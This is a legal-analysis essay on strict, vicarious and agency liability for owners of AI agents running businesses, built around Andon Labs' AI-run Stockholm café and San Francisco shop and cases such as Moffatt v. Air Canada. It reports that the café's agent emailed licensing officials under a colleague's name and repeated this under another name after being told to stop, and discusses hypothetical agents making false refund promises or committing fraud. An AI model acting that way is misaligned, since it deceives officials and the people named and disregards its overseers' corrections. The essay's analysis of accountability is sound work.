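# Strict, vicarious and product liability for owners of AI agents that run businesses

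## An AI-run café and the ways the law makes someone answer

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions itself. It can send an order, for example, whereas a chatbot would only draft one for a person to send. A few companies now let AI agents run shops, cafés and customer service with little human direction. These businesses must follow the same rules as any other, such as keeping food safe and giving waste to a licensed carrier. AI agents sometimes break these rules. Software has no money to pay damages and cannot go to prison, so nobody answers for the violation unless someone else is held responsible.

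The party most likely to be held responsible is the owner, meaning the person or company that uses an AI agent in its business and takes the profit (statutes often say "deployer"). Another possibility is the developer, the company that builds the AI model or the agent software and supplies it to the owner. Legal systems have several ways of holding these parties responsible, which differ in what a claimant or prosecutor has to prove and in what they lead a sensible owner to do beforehand. Under some rules the owner benefits from watching the AI agent closely, but under others an owner who does so can end up worse off than one who stays uninvolved.

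### The café in Stockholm

Andon Café opened in the Vasastan district of Stockholm on 18 April 2026 (Business Today, 2026). The company behind it, Andon Labs, is a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents by giving them "real tools and real money", according to Brooks's Associated Press story *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026). After finding premises, the company gave the lease and some starting capital to an AI agent called Mona and told it to run the café at a profit, according to *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, an AFP report published by Nova News. The team gave Mona few other instructions. It was to be friendly and easygoing, work out the operational details itself and ask for new tools if it needed them (Brooks, 2026).

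Mona then did most of a café manager's job. It read the lease and drew up a task list, whose critical items included the food business registration, the landlord's approvals and the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* gives these details, drawing on a post that Andon Labs published on 4 May. Mona set up the electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers. It advertised for baristas, interviewed applicants, hired two and has managed them since over Slack. It also struck its own deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 redeemable codes to give away free coffee, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. All of this has legal effect. For example, the electricity contract binds someone, and the food registration makes someone responsible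 for the kitchen.

Andon Labs remains the formal employer, so the baristas have guaranteed pay and ordinary legal protection whatever Mona decides. The company has also said it would intervene if an outcome were unacceptable, according to Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*. However, Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), a columnist's account of a visit in June, mentions a woman from Andon Labs who lived nearby and handled the register and the technical side, but rarely came by because Mona was meant to manage without her.

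The company also chose the AI model. Mona first ran on Google's Gemini, but by June the screen by the door showed OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The barista Kajetan Grzelczak thought the company wanted to compare the two. The columnist called the newer version a "busybody" because it counted stock down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. The company's decision changed both the developer behind Mona and Mona's habits as a manager, and customers had no reason to notice it.

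We treat Andon Labs as the owner here because it employs the staff and controls the AI agent. An owner can put a business in a separate company, which can change who pays, as the law on polluting plants shows.

Many of Mona's mistakes cost only money. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. The baristas put up a shelf where customers could see its oddest purchases.

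Other mistakes affected people outside the business. Mona wrote to Stockholm's alcohol licensing department under the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would reply faster to a human name. After somebody told it to stop, it did the same thing under a different colleague's name, PYMNTS reports.

Mona then applied online for the police permit needed for outdoor tables. The application did not require BankID, the electronic identification that Swedes use to prove who they are. Mona included a sketch it had generated without having seen the street. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona eventually got the permit. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), who quoted the company's description of the episode, objected in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that such experiments take time from people who never agreed to take part. He argued that a human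 should stay in the loop for any outgoing action that affects others.

The staff also had complaints. Mona often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which Brooks calls "a workplace no-no in Sweden"; PYMNTS says it managed them "around the clock". It is unclear whether any of this broke Swedish labour law. *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, refers to labour rights violations in one place and to no direct harm in another, and an AI model wrote its summary. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that the Swedish labour protection authorities scrutinised the café and that it passed their inspection.

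Nearly everything known about the emails and the sketch comes from Andon Labs. The company's work is finding ways AI agents fail, so it has a reason to publish vivid failures, and perhaps to pick the most vivid, but much less reason to make up an offence by its own business. Its account of the emails is therefore reasonably safe to rely on, although their exact wording and the licensing department's reaction would matter a good deal in court.

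The café was still open in November 2026 but still not making money. On most days it recorded fewer than ten purchases. On many of those days, Mona's token costs (the fees for running the AI model) matched or exceeded revenue, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

### The shop in San Francisco

Before the café, Andon Labs set up a similar shop in San Francisco called Andon Market, which sells books, candles, games and branded merchandise. It is run by Luna, an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna received $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, with the instruction to open a store and make a profit. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that Luna chooses the products and sets the prices.

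In August 2026 the shop dismissed a worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. People at Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and humans at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said that the lab would step in if a decision were illegal or unethical, and that he did not think this one was. It is unclear whether Luna or the humans made the decision. A court would probably consider who first questioned the worker's fit as well as who signed the dismissal letter.

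By mid-September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter for the news site SFGate who found no other customers in the shop and complained that people still had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions. At about the same time, Andon Labs announced Pion, a version of its business-running platform for other people to use, starting with a waiting list. Pion matters more legally than the dismissal does. In its own café and shop, Andon Labs supplies the agent software, runs the business and employs the staff. If a florist handed her shop to Pion, she would be the owner, Andon Labs and the company that trained the underlying model would both be developers, and each of the three could blame the other two.

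### Four test violations

The same four violations, one real and three invented, are the test cases for each branch of law. The café is in Sweden, but the rules come from several countries, so the analysis covers how each rule would apply to such facts, not what a Stockholm court would decide.

The false email is the documented case. Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department in one employee's name and, after a correction, did so again in another's. Nobody is known to have lost money, but the officials were mistaken about who was writing to them, and two employees had their names under statements they had not made.

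The contaminated sandwich is hypothetical, but the case is based on real events. Grzelczak wanted a proper sandwich fridge. Mona checked the price and bought a cheaper cold plate, and the sandwiches the staff made in advance went bad before anyone bought them, Nextgov/FCW reports. Mona then agreed to stop having them made ahead. Suppose it had not agreed, one sandwich had sat on the plate too long, and the customer who ate it had spent three days in hospital. Emrah Karakaya, who teaches industrial economics at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, raised nearly the same case with Brooks in May, asking who is to blame if a customer gets food poisoning.

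The grease discharge is also invented. Mona compares prices for removing the café's waste grease and hires the cheapest haulier, who has no licence to carry waste. The driver empties the load into a storm drain, and it runs into a lake. The real Andon Café has no stove and produces little grease, so it is unlikely to cause this kind of pollution. The example is useful because the damage falls on people who were not customers and because an outside contractor does the dumping.

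The last invented case is a false refund promise. A customer pays a deposit for a private party, but on the evening nobody at the café is expecting guests. (Mona really did book an event for 150 people and fail to tell the staff.) The customer complains, and Mona promises in writing to return the whole deposit. The café later refuses because its terms don't allow refunds. Such a promise is plausible, since an AI agent in an earlier vending-machine simulation told customers it would issue refunds and never did.

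### Damages, penalties and convictions

Civil liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for a loss. The injured person sues, and if the court accepts the claim, it orders the defendant to pay damages, a sum meant to put the claimant in the position they would have been in if the harm had not happened. In English-speaking countries, the claimant wins by showing that their version of events is more likely than not to be true.

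Public authorities, such as food inspectorates and environmental agencies, impose regulatory penalties. They can fine a business, order it to change its practices, or withdraw its permit, even if nobody has suffered a loss. In many legal systems they do so without first going to court.

A crime leads to a prosecution and, if the court is sure of guilt, a conviction. Human offenders may go to prison. Companies pay fines and can also lose contracts and licences because of a conviction. An owner can usually insure against damages but often cannot insure against a criminal fine, so a fine may affect its decisions very differently from damages of the same amount.

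A single event can lead to a civil claim, regulatory action and a prosecution. The customer with food poisoning sues for hospital bills and lost wages, the inspectorate closes the kitchen, and a prosecutor charges the company with selling unsafe food. The other test violations are less likely to lead to all three. The loss from the grease is spread over everyone who uses the lake, and few of them have lost enough to hire a lawyer, so most of the enforcement falls to the authorities. The deposit belongs to one person with a clear claim, but the sum may be too small to justify a lawsuit. It is hard to find a civil claimant for the false email, since the licensing department lost only some time, so any legal response would come through the licence decision or the criminal courts.

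### Negligence, strict liability and vicarious liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and so caused the damage. How much care is reasonable depends on the danger. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a defendant is negligent if the precaution it skipped would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss. In that case, a barge had broken loose in New York harbour while the man who supervised it was ashore, and the court held that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight.

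Similarly, the owner of a café with no human manager could have someone check the cold plate every morning or approve every outgoing email. Hand's formula counts that person's wages as the cost of the precaution, so an owner can argue that approving everything costs as much as a manager and defeats the purpose of having an AI agent. That argument works only against blanket approval. An owner could require approval just for messages to public authorities, of which a café sends few, and let the agent send bread orders without it. After the first false email, that precaution looks cheap and the danger obvious, so a court would find it easier to hold the owner careless for the second email than for the first. Even then, the claimant would need some damage to claim for, and the email caused hardly any.

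Under strict liability, someone can be liable even if they took care. The claimant still has to prove the harm and its cause, but the café cannot then defend itself by showing that it used thermometers and checklists, although this might reduce a fine. Many offences in food and environmental law are less strict. The prosecutor need not prove fault, but the defendant can avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable precautions, which lawyers call a due diligence defence.

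Care decides the outcome both in a negligence claim and in an offence with a due diligence defence, but in negligence the customer has to prove that the owner was careless, while under the defence the owner has to prove that they took care. The burden of proof matters a great deal when an AI agent made the decision, because there may be no good evidence of why it did so. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs' technical staff told Brooks that Mona's repeated orders probably came from its limited context window, the amount of text that the model can take into account at once. When an old order drops out of the window, Mona has no memory of having placed it. Asking Mona afterwards why it bought the cold plate may therefore produce an answer with little connection to the purchase. A due diligence defence makes this lack of evidence the owner's problem rather than the customer's, which gives the owner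 a reason to keep records.

Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong committed by someone else, usually an employer's liability for a wrong by an employee. The employee must have committed the wrong within the scope of employment. A barista who scalds a customer while serving is acting within that scope, but one who gets into a fight on holiday is not. If these conditions are met, the employer is liable however carefully it chose and trained the employee. Vicarious liability is therefore a form of strict liability for the employer, although it depends on a wrong by someone else.

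This last requirement is the difficult one for an AI agent. If a barista carelessly leaves the sandwich in the sun, Andon Labs pays because it employs the barista. But if the barista sensibly followed a faulty preparation schedule that Mona had drawn up, the barista did nothing wrong. Mona is not a person in law and cannot commit a wrong, so strictly speaking there is nothing for the owner to be vicariously liable for. It seems odd that the customer's claim should get weaker because software has replaced the manager.

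One response is to extend the doctrine and treat the AI agent like an employee. The reasons for making employers pay apply here too: the owner picked the AI agent, can switch it off and keeps the takings. But it is hard to decide when the AI agent has done "wrong". Courts measure an employee against a reasonable person doing the same job. They could measure an AI agent against a competent human manager or against other AI agents of its generation, and Mona might fail the first test but pass the second. The human standard seems better for the customer, because the illness is just as bad whichever test applies, but a court would have to choose it.

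The haulier is a person and plainly did wrong, but he is an independent contractor, and a customer is generally not liable for a contractor's wrongs. But an owner may be liable for choosing a contractor carelessly, and some duties stay with the owner whomever it hires. In the grease case Mona made the careless choice, so the question is again whether Andon Labs was careless in letting Mona choose without a licence check.

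Product liability is a maker's or seller's liability for harm caused by a defective product. If the preparation schedule was dangerous because of a flaw in the model or the agent software, the customer might claim against the developer that supplied it, without having to show that the café did anything wrong. The café can also face a product liability claim, because the sandwich it sold is a product.

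### The mental element

Many offences and some civil wrongs, including fraud, require a mental element: intent, knowledge or recklessness. A person acts with intent if they mean to bring about the result, with knowledge if they are aware of the facts that make the act wrongful, and recklessly if they see a serious risk and go ahead without a good reason.

If a human manager had sent the false email, the mental element would be easy to prove, because the manager would have knowingly used a colleague's name instead of their own to get a quicker answer. Mona's stated reasoning shows the same purpose, if software can have one. But a prosecutor needs a defendant, and nothing published suggests that anybody at Andon Labs intended the first email or knew about it before it was sent.

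The second email is different because by then someone had discovered the first, told Mona to stop, and left it able to write to the department again. Whether that was reckless depends on what this person believed, since someone who honestly thought one instruction would be enough did not see the risk. People who test AI agents for a living would have some trouble claiming that, but the florist with her new Pion account might well be believed. The mental element therefore tends to protect the owners who least understand the agents they have put in charge.

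Requiring proof of knowledge also gives an owner a reason not to monitor the agent. An owner who reads the outgoing mail every evening will find out about the first false email, and from then on has knowledge that a prosecutor can use. The doctrine of wilful blindness partly addresses this problem by treating a person who deliberately avoids confirming a suspicion as knowing the truth. It is much less effective against an owner who never set up any checks and so never suspected anything.

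### AI agents and legal agents

Lawyers used the word "agent" long before programmers did, and the two uses are easy to confuse. A legal agent is a person or company that the law treats as acting on behalf of another person or company, the principal, and under the principal's control. A sales representative who signs an order for her firm is a legal agent, so the order binds the firm and she does not have to pay for the goods herself. She owes the firm loyalty and obedience. If she cheats a customer, the customer can sue both her and the firm.

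Mona does the first part of this job. When it signs up for electricity, the supplier expects payment from the café. But Mona cannot agree to act for anyone in the sense that a contract requires, owes no duties that a court could enforce, and has no money of its own, since the balance on the café's screen belongs to the company. An AI agent is therefore not a legal agent, even if its developer calls it an agent. It is still an open question whether courts should apply the rules about legal agents by analogy to the owner of an AI agent, or treat the AI agent as equipment, like a vending machine, whose every output is the owner's own act.

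The choice affects the customer's claim to the deposit. If Mona is equipment, its promise of a refund is the café's promise. If the rules about legal agents apply, the café can argue that Mona had no authority to promise refunds, and the customer has to reply that it appeared to have that authority. This would be a good reply, since nobody else was answering the telephone, but the customer would have to win an extra argument over a sum that was hardly worth disputing in the first place.

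### How carefully and how much

An owner can reduce the harm its AI agent does in two ways. The owner can run the agent more carefully, with a better fridge, a spending limit and a person who reads the letters to the authorities. Or it can use the agent less, for fewer tasks or in one café instead of ten. Economists call the first the level of care and the second the level of activity. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that the two main liability rules treat them differently.

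Under negligence, an owner that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, and even a well-run kitchen occasionally makes someone ill. The owner therefore has a good reason to be careful, but it ignores the remaining accidents when it decides whether to open another café. As a result, cafés are run carefully, but too many of them open. A court could in principle rule that opening a tenth café was itself unreasonable. Courts rarely do, because they would need to know what that café is worth to its owner and customers, and a judge hearing one food-poisoning case has no way to find out.

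Under strict liability the owner pays for every accident. It still takes care, since any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents saves the owner money. Because it also pays for the accidents that remain, it opens the tenth café only if the café is worth having after the food poisoning is paid for. The weakness of strict liability is that people who know they will be fully compensated have less reason to limit their own exposure. Shavell found that none of the usual rules leads both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity. This hardly matters for the grease, since the users of a lake can do little about a haulier they have never heard of.

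Shavell also distinguished harm to strangers, such as the people by the lake affected by the grease, from harm to customers, such as those who eat the sandwiches. If customers know how risky a café's food is, they will pay less for it or go elsewhere, so the owner loses revenue even when no court makes it pay damages. Strangers have no such influence, and customers have it only if they judge the risk correctly. The evidence from Stockholm on this is mixed. Business Today says that most people who walk in have no idea the manager is not human. Brooks, however, found that many patrons were amused to visit a business run by AI, though even they probably did not know how long the sandwiches had been on the plate.

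The line between care and activity is harder to draw for AI agents than for driving, where activity is the number of miles driven. Letting Mona handle permit applications could count as more activity, which a court applying negligence would mostly not review. It could also count as a careless way to run a café, and the court would then ask whether a person should have handled the applications. The more readily courts treat delegation as a question of care, the less the choice between negligence and strict liability matters. A court is more likely to treat it that way after a specific warning, such as the first false email, than when an owner has only handed over one more task.

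Strict liability also depends on the owner being able to pay. Nextgov/FCW reports that in June the screen in the café showed 18,486 kronor (less than $2,000) left of the starting 300,000. If the café were a separate company with no other assets, it would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages or fines it might owe. Such a company can lose only what it has left, however many people it makes ill, so no liability rule will lead it to buy the better fridge.

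Oversight, meaning what an owner does to check, limit, approve or correct an AI agent's actions, counts as care in Shavell's sense. In his analysis, care takes money or effort and makes accidents less likely, but has no other effect. Oversight can also change who is liable. When people at Andon Labs reviewed Luna's recommendation before dismissing the worker in San Francisco, they made an unlawful dismissal less likely. But they also took part in the decision, so if the dismissal had still been unlawful, the worker's lawyer would have had reason to question them first.

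## Agency law: an airline's chatbot and a hiring tool

The best-known decision on who is liable for a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight there from Vancouver. The site's chatbot said that the airline offered reduced fares after a death in the family, and that passengers could apply for them after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline did not accept applications after the trip, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within a week and spent months emailing the airline, whose representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Moffatt then brought a small claim.

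Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". The case became famous for this theory, which was Rivers's interpretation of the airline's argument. The argument would have been a poor defence even if a human employee had given the information, because companies are responsible for what their staff tell customers. Rivers replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

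Since the words were the airline's own, Rivers did not need vicarious liability, which would have required a wrong by the chatbot. He decided the case on negligent misrepresentation, which requires the usual elements of negligence, false information and reasonable reliance on it by the claimant. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. Moffatt's reliance was reasonable because a customer has no reason to think that one part of a website is more accurate than another.

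The finding of carelessness had less support. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used or how it had tested it, and Rivers inferred a lack of care almost directly from the wrong answer. *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, suggests that courts may be "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for what their chatbots tell customers. That reads a little too much into Moffatt, because an airline with good test records might have had a defence that Air Canada never tried. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff without giving the tribunal a copy.

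Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The two fares add up to ten dollars more than the total he used, so Moffatt was probably slightly underpaid.) Awards this small give an airline little reason to check every answer, because paying C$812 now and then is much cheaper and most customers misled over a similar amount will never bring a claim.

### German courts and the company's own words

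A Munich regional court took a similar view of AI-generated text in LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May. Two related publishing companies had complained about AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. When someone typed the parent company's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for a scam. The summary for that search began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and surprise invoices. Google's AI had confused the publishers with unrelated firms, and none of the pages it linked to connected the two.

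Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. For that reason, German case law requires ordinary search engines to act only after someone points out an obvious violation. The court refused to extend this leniency to the summaries because they contained new statements with their own wording and structure. It treated the statements as Google's because Google had introduced the AI and was the only one with any influence over its algorithms. Like Rivers, the judges did not accept that readers should have checked the links.

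The publishers asked for an order to stop the statements, and did not seek damages. German courts grant such an order without proof of fault, and Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The judges left open whether Google would have been responsible before anyone complained, because the publishers had already complained twice. Google had replied to their first email that it could not process complaints sent to that address. If companies are responsible only after a complaint, they will have a reason to make complaining difficult. Google planned to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

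Vetrugno (2026) takes the broad view in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that any company which puts a generative system between itself and the public now "owns what that system says". However, the Munich court relied on Google's control over the algorithms, which a café that rents its AI model does not have. A decision by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm two weeks earlier fits the café better. The website chatbot of Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company run by two German doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, falsely described the two as specialists in aesthetic medicine. The court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct, as the law firm Härting explains in *A chatbot gone astray*. DLA Piper adds that the court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, whatever data lay behind its answers, and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

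The Hamm case also ended in an order to stop. The German decisions make it easier for a customer who wants a deposit back to argue that Mona's words count as the café's, but they still need a legal ground for claiming money.

### The vendor as legal agent

None of these courts needed agency law, but an American employment case applied it to a company rather than a program. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a supplier of human resources software, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him and other applicants at the many employers that use them. American anti-discrimination statutes apply to employers, which they define to include employers' agents. Workday had not offered Mobley a job or refused him one on its own account, so he needed another way to bring it within that definition.

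In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco let the case against Workday go ahead. She rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants, which would make it their agent, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). The legal agent here would be Workday, a corporation that can agree to act for someone and can pay damages. Its software has no legal status of its own in the case.

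At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so Lin has not found that Workday discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). In June 2026 she ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law and a claim that its software picks up signs of disability, such as gaps in an employment history. Workday responded that its tools do not make hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

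More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse class treatment for the other claims, which it says could cover millions of applicants. Lin is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues, among other things, that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide separately for each job whether Workday had acted as an agent.

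If Workday is right about this, the same software could make Workday a legal agent of an employer that accepts its rankings without checking them, but only a supplier to one whose recruiters read every application. Both employers would be responsible for their own discrimination, but only the careless one would have a second defendant to share the liability. Similarly, the more decisions the florist leaves to Pion, Andon Labs' platform for running businesses, the easier it may be to argue that Andon Labs was acting as her agent as well as her supplier.

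### Why an AI agent cannot be a legal agent

The usual starting point for American agency law is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the case law. It is not binding, but courts often follow it. Its definition of agency requires that the principal and the agent both consent and that the principal control the agent (quoted in Kolt, *Governing AI Agents*, 2026). Both must be persons, meaning human beings or organisations that can hold rights and owe obligations.

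Mona fails this test because it has no rights or obligations, so no one has to decide whether software can consent. In a comment, the drafters classed computer programs as "instrumentalities" of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the consequences for the user are the same as with any other tool.

The comment's reason for this position had little to do with how capable programs were. A much more capable Mona would still have no assets or legal duties unless new law gave it some. This weakens the argument that the comment is out of date because it describes the position "at present" and no program in 2006 could have read a lease and hired two baristas.

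The United States Congress had already dealt with part of the problem in the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 (the E-SIGN Act). The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to a message, without a person reviewing it at the time. That describes Mona fairly well. Under the Act, nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

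That proviso leaves the question of when an electronic agent's actions count as its owner's to other law, because Congress did not answer it. Despite the name, an electronic agent is not a legal agent. The Act would defeat an objection by the café that no human had seen the refund promise before it went out, but it would not help either side if the café said that Mona had no power to promise refunds.

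### Whether Mona could promise the refund

The decision in Moffatt offers little help to the customer whose party never happened, because that customer paid the deposit before Mona promised anything. The promise therefore did not cause the loss, whereas Moffatt bought the tickets after reading the false advice. Damages for misrepresentation would put the customer where they would have been if Mona had never made the promise, which is still without a refund. The answer would be different if the customer had trusted the promise and let the deadline for disputing the card payment pass.

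A simpler claim is that the café took money for a party and did not hold one. A no-refund term is a weak defense to that claim. But the café may dispute the facts, for example by saying that the customer never confirmed the date. The promise then becomes valuable because it can settle the dispute. The customer drops the complaint in exchange for the deposit. American courts generally enforce such a bargain if Mona could make it on the café's behalf.

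If Mona is a tool, the café has made a written offer and the customer has accepted it. The café could perhaps avoid the contract by showing that the offer was an obvious mistake. That would work if Mona had promised ten times the deposit, but not if Mona had offered only to return the deposit, as an apologetic business would be expected to do.

If a court applies the rules on legal agents by analogy, it has to decide whether Mona had authority. A legal agent has actual authority to do something if they reasonably believe, from the principal's words and conduct, that the principal wants them to do it. It makes little sense to investigate what Mona itself believed, so the court would have to ask what a sensible human manager would have understood from the same instructions. Mona was told to be friendly and work out the details, and a manager with those instructions would reasonably think they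 could settle a complaint over one deposit. If Andon Labs had also given Mona the terms and told it to follow them, the manager could no longer reasonably think so, and Mona would have had no actual authority to settle the complaint.

Apparent authority depends on what the customer could reasonably believe from what the principal did, so it is not enough that Mona presented itself as the manager. Here the owner put Mona in charge of the café's email and left nobody else to deal with bookings. Mona had already made its own deals with other customers, and if the café honoured them, it showed the public that it would stand by what Mona agreed. The instruction to follow the terms matters only if the customer knew about it. The customer should therefore win on apparent authority even if Mona had no actual authority.

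An owner can avoid this result without supervising anything, by stating in every email that only a named human can approve refunds. A customer who has read that line has no good reason to believe Mona's promise. Courts may be unsympathetic if the line is in grey type at the bottom, since Rivers rejected the idea that customers should double-check a company's statements. But a clear notice would probably work, and it costs less than paying someone to read the emails.

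Reading the emails carries a small legal risk. Under the rule on ratification, a principal who learns of an unauthorised bargain and keeps its benefit may be treated as having agreed to it. An owner who sees Mona's promise and says nothing while the customer withdraws a complaint could therefore be bound by it. This risk is a weak reason not to read the emails, because apparent authority would probably have bound the owner anyway, and an owner who reads the promise the same evening can still correct it before the customer relies on it.

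### Treating the AI agent as an employee

Whether a promise binds the café depends on the agent's authority. An employer's liability for an employee's tort (a civil wrong such as negligence or fraud) is usually vicarious, under a doctrine American lawyers call respondeat superior, or "let the master answer". Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, the scope of employment covers work the employer has assigned and other conduct under the employer's control, but not an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

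Anat Lior argued in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) for applying this rule to AI by analogy. The person who puts the AI to work would take the employer's place and be strictly liable for the harm it does. It would not matter that the AI cannot be sued, since claimants usually sue the employer, who has the money. The analogy also solves the problem that the AI itself commits no legal wrong, because a court would ask whether its conduct would have been a tort if a person had done it.

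Suppose Mona knew the terms ruled out a refund but promised one just to stop the customer from posting a bad review, and the customer then missed the card company's deadline. A human manager who did this would have committed fraud, and because answering complaints is part of a manager's work, the café would have to pay. An order from Andon Labs never to promise refunds would not change the result, because employers are also liable for work that employees do in a forbidden way. It is less clear how this applies to Mona, because software may not be able to have the intent that fraud requires.

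Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), objects that the scope rule leaves gaps. He writes mainly about developers, but his example also involves a user. An AI agent goes online to buy party supplies, gets into an unrelated exchange with a stranger and defrauds them. Because the fraud has nothing to do with the task, treating it as part of the AI agent's employment would stretch the doctrine badly. If it falls outside that employment, the stranger would have no vicarious claim against the user or the developer.

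This is right as a reading of section 7.07, though such cases may be rarer for AI agents than for people. Employees go off on their own business because they have lives outside work, whereas Mona has no personal expenses or grudges. Most of its odd decisions, including the emails in its colleagues' names, were attempts to do the café's work, so they fall within the scope of employment. The difficult cases are more likely to involve outsiders. If a customer tricks Mona into sending threats to a rival café, the threats serve the customer's purpose, not the owner's. A court could still base liability on the owner's power to restrict everything Mona does, which goes far beyond any employer's power over an employee. Ramakrishnan would call that a new kind of vicarious liability, with some justification.

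He concedes that the employee analogy has one advantage. Negligence law protects people's bodies and property well, but it generally gives no claim for purely financial loss unless the parties have a special relationship. He imagines that a user tells a model to keep an online business profitable, and the model defrauds an innocent person to do so. The victim may have no negligence claim against a developer who failed to test the model for such behaviour. Vicarious liability would fill this gap by treating the fraud as the model's own tort. He would prefer to extend negligence instead, partly because vicarious liability would not reach others who contributed, such as a firm that did the safety testing badly.

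The party customer needs this help less than a stranger would, because a business and its customer already have the kind of relationship that Rivers based Air Canada's duty of care on.

### What counts as a negligent AI agent

Most of the harm from an AI-run café would come from carelessness rather than fraud, so the employee analogy needs a way to tell when an AI agent has been careless. Ramakrishnan thinks deliberate wrongs are the easier case, because software that pursues goals can have intentions in the relevant sense. Negligence often means that someone weighed a risk badly, but a model may produce an answer without any weighing that a court could examine.

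Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed a way around this in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They would hold AI programs, and the people who use them, to objective standards of behaviour that do not depend on what the program intended. They also argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent. For the refund, the court would ask whether a reasonably careful manager who had the café's terms to hand would have made that promise. It can answer without knowing how the model works.

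Another response to the problem is to use statistics and treat an AI system as negligent if it performs worse than an appropriate baseline. Ramakrishnan's leading example of this approach is Mihailis Diamantis's *Reasonable AI* (2025). A court could compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of careful doctors doing similar work, or a driverless car's crash rate with that of ordinary cars.

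Ramakrishnan doubts that courts can find the right baseline. If nearly all competent doctors come to rely on one diagnostic model, their error rate will be the model's, and by this test the model can never be negligent. A general-purpose system, such as a household assistant that malfunctions and burns the house down, may have no human equivalent. He doesn't think comparing AI agents with one another solves the problem, because he sees no principled way to decide whether the comparison should cover the same model, industry or surrounding software.

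These objections apply more strongly to general-purpose developers than to café owners. People have managed cafés for centuries, and handling a complaint about a deposit is an ordinary part of the job, so courts already have a human standard to apply. They could keep using it even if AI agents came to run most cafés, though it would be awkward for judges to imagine a kind of manager who had become rare.

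A more serious problem with the statistical test is that it averages over all of an agent's decisions. Mona might handle a thousand complaints better than any human and then make one promise that no human manager would have made. Judged by its error rate, Mona would not be negligent, and the customer who got that promise would lose. Courts do not treat people this way. A driver with a clean thirty-year record is still liable for running one red light. For a single customer with a single complaint, the Ayres and Balkin standard is fairer and easier to apply. The statistical test does have one practical merit, because an owner who hoped to rely on it would have to keep count of its AI agent's mistakes.

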